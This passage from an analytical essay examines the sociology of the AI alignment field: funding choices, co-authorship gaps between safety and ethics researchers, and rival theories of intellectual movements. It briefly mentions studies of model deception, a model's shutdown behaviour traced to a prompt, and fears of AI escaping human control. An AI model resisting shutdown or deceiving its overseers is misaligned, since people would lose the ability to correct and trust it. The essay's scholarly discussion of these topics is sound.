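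Summerfield and colleagues made a strong case that some of the methods were weak, but a much weaker one that shared concern had caused the weakness, since preprints, hype and poor peer review are common throughout machine learning. A better test would be to give the same transcripts to safety researchers and other machine learning researchers, without telling them what the experiment was meant to show, and compare how often each group saw deception.

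### How should funders and researchers divide their effort?

The coalition kept some unpopular research alive, but eight people are too few to maintain much of a research tradition. Companies already pay for human feedback and much of interpretability research, so a donor's money probably makes more difference to theory, or to work on making AI accept correction. How much to spend on such work depends on how likely AI's design is to change. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if they arrive soon, while Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models. Someone unsure which view is right should put most effort into current models and reserve a smaller, stable share for work that would still apply if AI's design changed.

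The researcher Richard Ngo thought the coalition had reduced variety in a less obvious way. In a comment on the DeepMind announcement, he suggested that effective altruism had taught his generation to choose projects by their expected impact, which steered them away from the open-ended curiosity behind great discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues answered this kind of objection by saying that researchers already enjoy curiosity-driven work and tend to do too much of it. They themselves look for signs of progress within about two weeks.

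Ngo's examples are people whose curiosity led to results, and many others must have followed theirs and found nothing useful. Still, a two-week check favours projects that show results quickly, and if the whole field used one, it would probably miss ideas that take longer to develop. Funders could guard against this by giving a few researchers several years of support without asking them to explain how each project will prevent a catastrophe.

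Some premises shared by most of the agendas have received less scrutiny than the disputes among them. Großmann challenges one of these, that alignment is a property of a single system that researchers can establish once and for all. He cites proofs that no general procedure can verify such properties in every case, but acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which don't rule out useful guarantees for a particular system. His social argument is harder to answer. AIs that behave well individually could still do great harm together, for instance by competing for resources or gradually changing what people value. Christiano's account of gradual failure raised a similar worry, but most technical work has examined one model at a time.

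People who share a premise are rarely the best people to test it, so funders could pay sceptics to design some of the experiments and ask both sides to agree beforehand on what result would change their minds. This need not cost much, since the DeepMind team explained the shutdown behaviour by reading the model's reasoning and rewriting a prompt.

AI companies also affect which questions researchers study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Two former employees may not be typical, but companies have a clear incentive to avoid research that might embarrass them or slow down a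 product, and this would leave gaps in what gets studied.

Independent researchers and their funders should look for those gaps. They have less reason to add to work that others already fund, such as evaluations. Evaluations received about $97 million of the grants in the dataset, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from governments. Researchers inside companies are more useful on problems that require early access to the most capable models. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity before its release to find out what the standard tests had missed.

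## Does movement theory explain the coalition better than other accounts?

Researchers in AI ethics study how AI systems discriminate, invade people's privacy or make decisions that nobody can challenge. They share several technical problems with alignment researchers, including how to understand an opaque model and how people can supervise an automated system. Few of them share the concern about existential risk, and the two fields have mostly stayed apart. Researchers in agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability had less technical work in common than these two fields do, yet they argued on the same forums for years.

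We would expect this if the concern held the alignment coalition together. But ethics researchers also had different funders, conferences and friends, so several other theories could explain the same pattern.

### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

One way to find out is to trace who writes papers with whom. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using one list of safety keywords and one of ethics keywords. A language model then discarded the irrelevant results, leaving 6,442 papers. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if its keywords came from only one list and "mixed" if they came from both, and labelled authors in the same way. Their map of collaborations covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

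One co-authorship study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Judging by its separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), that share would have been about 51% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. However, just over half of the authors on the study's map were mixed, meaning they worked on both subjects. The study's three percentages are consistent if the calculation left these authors out or assigned each of them to one field, so the 83.1% figure may hide how many researchers work on both.

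Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors through chains of co-authors. Five steps were enough to link 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the cross-field figure rose to 21.5%, so some of the separation is real. But ethics researchers were linked to each other even less often than to safety researchers, which makes AI ethics look more like a loose collection of groups than a rival camp.

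The study stressed how much contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the network's general shape. The study's safety keywords also include "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules), "testing" and "validation", which many people use without thinking of extinction. The study is therefore better evidence about technical specialties than about the effect of existential concern.

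*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a sample closer to the alignment coalition. It compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. Both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and ways to learn what people value. A language model scored papers on how seriously they engaged with the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' ideas.

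| Type of paper | Engages with the other field? | Combines the two fields' ideas? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |

The first row, disengagement, contains 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other field, but their scoring also includes papers in which the other field never comes up. Most papers on making image recognition reliable have no reason to mention AI ethics. No one has scored papers on agent foundations for how seriously they engage with interpretability. Those papers might look just as disengaged, since MIRI's theorists and Olah's group argued far more on forums than in their technical papers.

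Among the few papers that engaged with the other field, moral reasoning was a subject of about 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. About 44% of each group discussed catastrophe and how people should think about it. None of the papers in either group dealt with robustness against attack, although both fields work on it and about 20% of disengaged papers did. The two fields usually engaged with each other over values and catastrophe, and hardly ever because they needed the same engineering.

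### Did the missing concern keep them apart?

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the two camps are partly a stereotype, since many people agree with elements of both. But it also argues that one root difference is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to others about urgency, money, regulation, and whether people who warn of rogue AI are sincere.

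This supports the view that the concern mattered, but Bristow and colleagues list other differences too. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian wish to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who are already badly off. So two researchers who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could still choose different work. The fields also grew out of different disciplines, with different standards for good research.

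In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI*, participants from both fields described similar goals, and the main barrier seemed to be a more practical one: finding the right people and expertise. But the researchers recruited mainly through a conference designed to bring safety and ethics together, so their participants were probably unusually willing to cooperate. Even in this group, one participant complained that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

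The two fields differed in their concerns, funding, friendships and academic training, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. *Mind the Gap!* blames separate conferences, departments and funding, but has no data on grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding or social ties either, and acknowledge that these may be the main causes of the hostility.

It would be more useful to find people who had one of these things without the others. Some computer science professors took the FTX Future Fund's money but treated it as an ordinary grant, while Anthropic's researchers no longer needed grants but still argued with the rest of the coalition. Both examples suggest that money alone did not make someone a member, though neither is a controlled comparison.

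The comparison with ethics shows that shared technical problems were not enough to bring people together. Needing each other's results was not the main thing that united the alignment groups.

### What would the rival theories predict?

Six other accounts could explain why the alignment groups stayed together.

| Account | What united the groups | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Common values and ways of judging knowledge | Members cannot agree on what counts as evidence |
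| Donor-built sector | Money from a few foundations | Groups stay in contact after finding other income |
| Shared ideology | A common vision of humanity's future | People who reject the vision join anyway |
| Strategic action field | Competition over the same stakes | Members stop responding to their rivals |
| Immature science | Common questions without an agreed method | Disputes continue after one method succeeds |
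| Persuasion | Arguments that convinced each member | Whether people accept the arguments depends mainly on whom they know |

The first account, from political science, is that the groups formed an "epistemic community." Peter Haas, who popularized the term in 1992, required members to share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of valid knowledge and a policy goal. The alignment groups roughly shared values, but they disagreed about how AI would cause a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Christiano could hardly agree on what counted as evidence about takeoff. Ahmed and her colleagues used a looser definition, which fits better because the groups did share habits such as forum debate and forecasting. But calling the groups an epistemic community in this looser sense explains less about what held them together.

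Campos and Schiff give the fullest version of the donor account. They say it is difficult to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which they put at $330 million by 2023. They also explain why groups in a donor-built sector would keep disagreeing. An environmental charity can measure water quality, but funders can't observe repeated extinctions and learn from them, so they have to judge projects by indirect signs of progress. Which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about AI.

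Asking what would have happened without a grant adds to the uncertainty. Critics of the $30 million grant to OpenAI argued that it helped the company speed up AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. The two sides could agree on every fact about the grant and still disagree about whether it did good, because nobody can observe the alternative.

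This explains well why one donor's money did not produce one agenda, but less well why groups with other sources of income stayed in contact. A field can also gain influence without relying so heavily on one donor. Campos and Schiff themselves note that AI ethics was unusually successful at getting its concerns into government policy documents.

The ideological account is more hostile. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism with three related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority.) They argue that these movements have roots in eugenics and have made the pursuit of AGI seem central to humanity's future. Bristow and colleagues record the replies that the acronym conflates distinct ideas and that preventing a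 catastrophe could be worthwhile whatever else those who support the effort believe.

Gebru and Torres are right that the founders came largely from these circles, and Campos and Schiff tell much the same history without the accusation. Gebru and Torres's account also explains why many ethics researchers wanted nothing to do with alignment. But it doesn't explain why people with similar backgrounds, such as the leaders of MIRI and Anthropic, reached opposite conclusions about building AI. Nor does it easily explain why Russell, Hinton and Bengio took up the concern after long careers in mainstream AI. The second reply is correct about the danger itself, because an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true.

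*Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam 2010) treats conflict as normal. A strategic action field is a social arena whose members know each other and understand what is at stake, who has power and which tactics are acceptable. They may still think the distribution of power is unfair or interpret each other's moves differently. "Incumbents" have the most influence and benefit most from the rules, while "challengers" usually follow the rules and wait for an opening.

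The theory fits the alignment groups well in some respects. They competed for the same money and recruits and knew each other's positions in detail. MIRI was an incumbent in the early years and became a challenger as AI companies gained influence. The theory also allows a field's boundaries to change with the issue. For example, American colleges usually compete with a few similar institutions, but Fligstein and McAdam think about 2,500 of them would probably unite against a law that threatened their tax status.

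By that reasoning, safety and ethics researchers might have united against AI companies in 2023. *Mind the Gap!* cites broad support for the pause letter as common ground between them, but Bristow and colleagues document strong criticism from ethics researchers, who thought the letter overemphasized speculative risks and ignored existing harms. The main weakness of the strategic action field concept here is that it fits either outcome, since it can treat cooperation as a coalition and conflict as competition for position.

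Alignment might also have been an immature science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described how a young science often contains rival schools, each starting from its own foundations. Eventually one school solves problems impressively enough to attract most newcomers, and the others fade. Research on electricity went through such a period before Benjamin Franklin's work in the mid-eighteenth century.

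This account explains why the agendas were so different, and the shift towards experiments on language models resembles the end of Kuhn's first stage. But alignment researchers were mostly arguing about machines that did not exist, while early students of electricity could all watch the same sparks. The disputes over AI companies and a pause also grew worse after language models largely settled what kind of AI to study. Those disputes are about what people should do, which Kuhn's theory was never meant to explain.

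The simplest account is that the arguments for worrying were good enough to persuade people, but the arguments for any particular remedy were not. This would explain why the surveys found broad concern but little agreement on what to do. It also fits Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds largely because of what language models could do, and whose careers and salaries did not depend on the coalition.

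Still, persuasion can't be the whole explanation, since LeCun and many ethics researchers heard the same arguments and rejected them. Field's experiment offers some further evidence of this, because short readings barely changed anyone's opinion. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" to explain how knowledge advances. The alignment coalition supports both parts of that remark, since persuasion explains why people worried about AI but not why they stayed in a coalition.

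### Two fields that did worse

Muehlhauser's case studies include two fields that resemble early alignment but had less success. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler popularized molecular nanotechnology, the idea that tiny machines could build almost anything atom by atom. The word caught on, but the American government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded him and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is that work, done by people who did not share Drexler's main idea.

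Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, hardly grew. By the mid-2010s, companies had preserved only about 250 people in half a century. A cryonicist's history, which may well be biased, describes how scientists who studied the effects of cold on living tissue changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

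Philanthropists sustained cryonics and molecular nanotechnology for decades, but both fields stayed small, so money was not enough. They lacked regular contact with the scientists they most needed to recruit, which fits Frickel and Gross's third proposition. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much early publicity and contempt for those scientists had contributed. Perhaps the fields stayed small simply because reviving frozen people and building atomic assemblers were unlikely ever to be possible.

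Alignment began with some of the same handicaps. The Singularity Institute wrote for a popular audience before it had done much technical work, and its founders later saw other people use "alignment" for research they thought irrelevant. Unlike Drexler, they kept a place in the field, including at the Puerto Rico conference. AI improved enormously, while nobody built Drexler's machines, and that progress probably did more than any choice of words to make alignment researchers worth listening to. Better diplomacy may also have helped.

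### Weaknesses in movement theory

Frickel and Gross's theory has no obvious place for that explanation, because it is neutral about whether ideas are true. This neutrality is sensible, because nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, and a historian who assumed the answer would tend to call one side's motives rational and the other's social. But it also means that the four propositions barely cover evidence. A historian could count the release of ChatGPT as a cause of the movement's growth without deciding who was right about extinction, but would have to add this cause to the theory.

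Success is also hard to define. If it means prestige and some institutional stability, as Frickel and Gross suggest, the coalition as a whole had both by 2026. But agent foundations had lost most of its researchers, and many of the founders thought the movement was failing at its real purpose, preventing a catastrophe. According to the notes in *R5*, the 2005 article left outcomes between total success and total failure for later research. Most movements probably fall in that range, so a researcher who chooses the measure of success after seeing the outcome can make the theory fit almost any case.

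*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* makes a different criticism, that the propositions are generalizations about helpful conditions rather than a general theory, and include little about how those conditions produce their effects. Charles Tilly, a sociologist of protest, had made the same criticism of research on political conflict: similar conditions can lead to very different outcomes, so the causal steps matter more. The grants to MIRI are an example. Anyone could have predicted that money would help an unpopular agenda survive, but the second proposition gives no reason to expect the more interesting causal step, in which the donor distrusted its own advisers enough to pay for research they did not admire.

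Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that later researchers had mostly extended the theory without challenging it, and that a case study cannot show what is generally true. He wanted studies that compared disciplines, countries and periods, to find out whether some kinds of institution are better at producing movements and whether movements come in waves, as political protests do. He was still looking for a systematic way to identify movements. Without one, researchers will tend to study movements that became well known and will miss those that never got a name.

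The history of bioethics is a useful comparison. American doctors were once the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but they neglected the subject. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and many students learned from textbooks by bioethicists, who were often philosophers or theologians. Muehlhauser estimates that roughly $10–20 million from foundations and other early funders played a major part in the change.

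Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies and kept their authority. He attributes the difference to the American Medical Association, which had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. Because the technology was roughly the same in both places, the comparison suggests that outsiders do best where the established profession has left a gap, as AI researchers did by ignoring alignment for years. But the case depends on one historian's account of two continents that differed in many other ways.

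### Which proposition does best?

The first proposition fits the evidence worst. Eminent critics helped alignment grow, but people with little scientific standing had started the movement well before those critics arrived. The evidence for the second is mixed. Money kept organizations going and paid for newcomers, yet agent foundations shrank despite its grants, and interpretability flourished with very few grants.

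The fourth proposition, on framing, looks more successful, because vague statements about danger did attract people who disagreed about remedies. However, it is almost circular. The usual evidence that a message resonated is that people joined, which is what the proposition is supposed to explain. A better test would be to ask people what they thought of a message before anyone knew whether the movement would succeed.

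The third proposition fits these cases best. Alignment researchers with incompatible agendas met the same recruits through the same forums, fellowships and offices, and stayed in contact even when they no longer shared a funder. Safety and ethics researchers shared technical problems but mostly met different people, and they stayed apart. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had donors but little access to the scientists they needed.

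Movement theory improves on the other accounts by placing more emphasis on where people meet. Explaining why people cared about AI risk in the first place still requires the persuasion account. The third proposition could also reverse cause and effect, because people who already share a concern will look for places to discuss it.

MATS and similar fellowships could help separate the effect of shared concern from the effect of having a place to meet. They now reject most applicants, many of whom presumably worry about AI as much as those they accept. Researchers could follow applicants who were narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, and see a few years later which of them still read and argued with supporters of rival agendas. If the two groups did so about equally, the shared concern probably mattered more than the meeting place.
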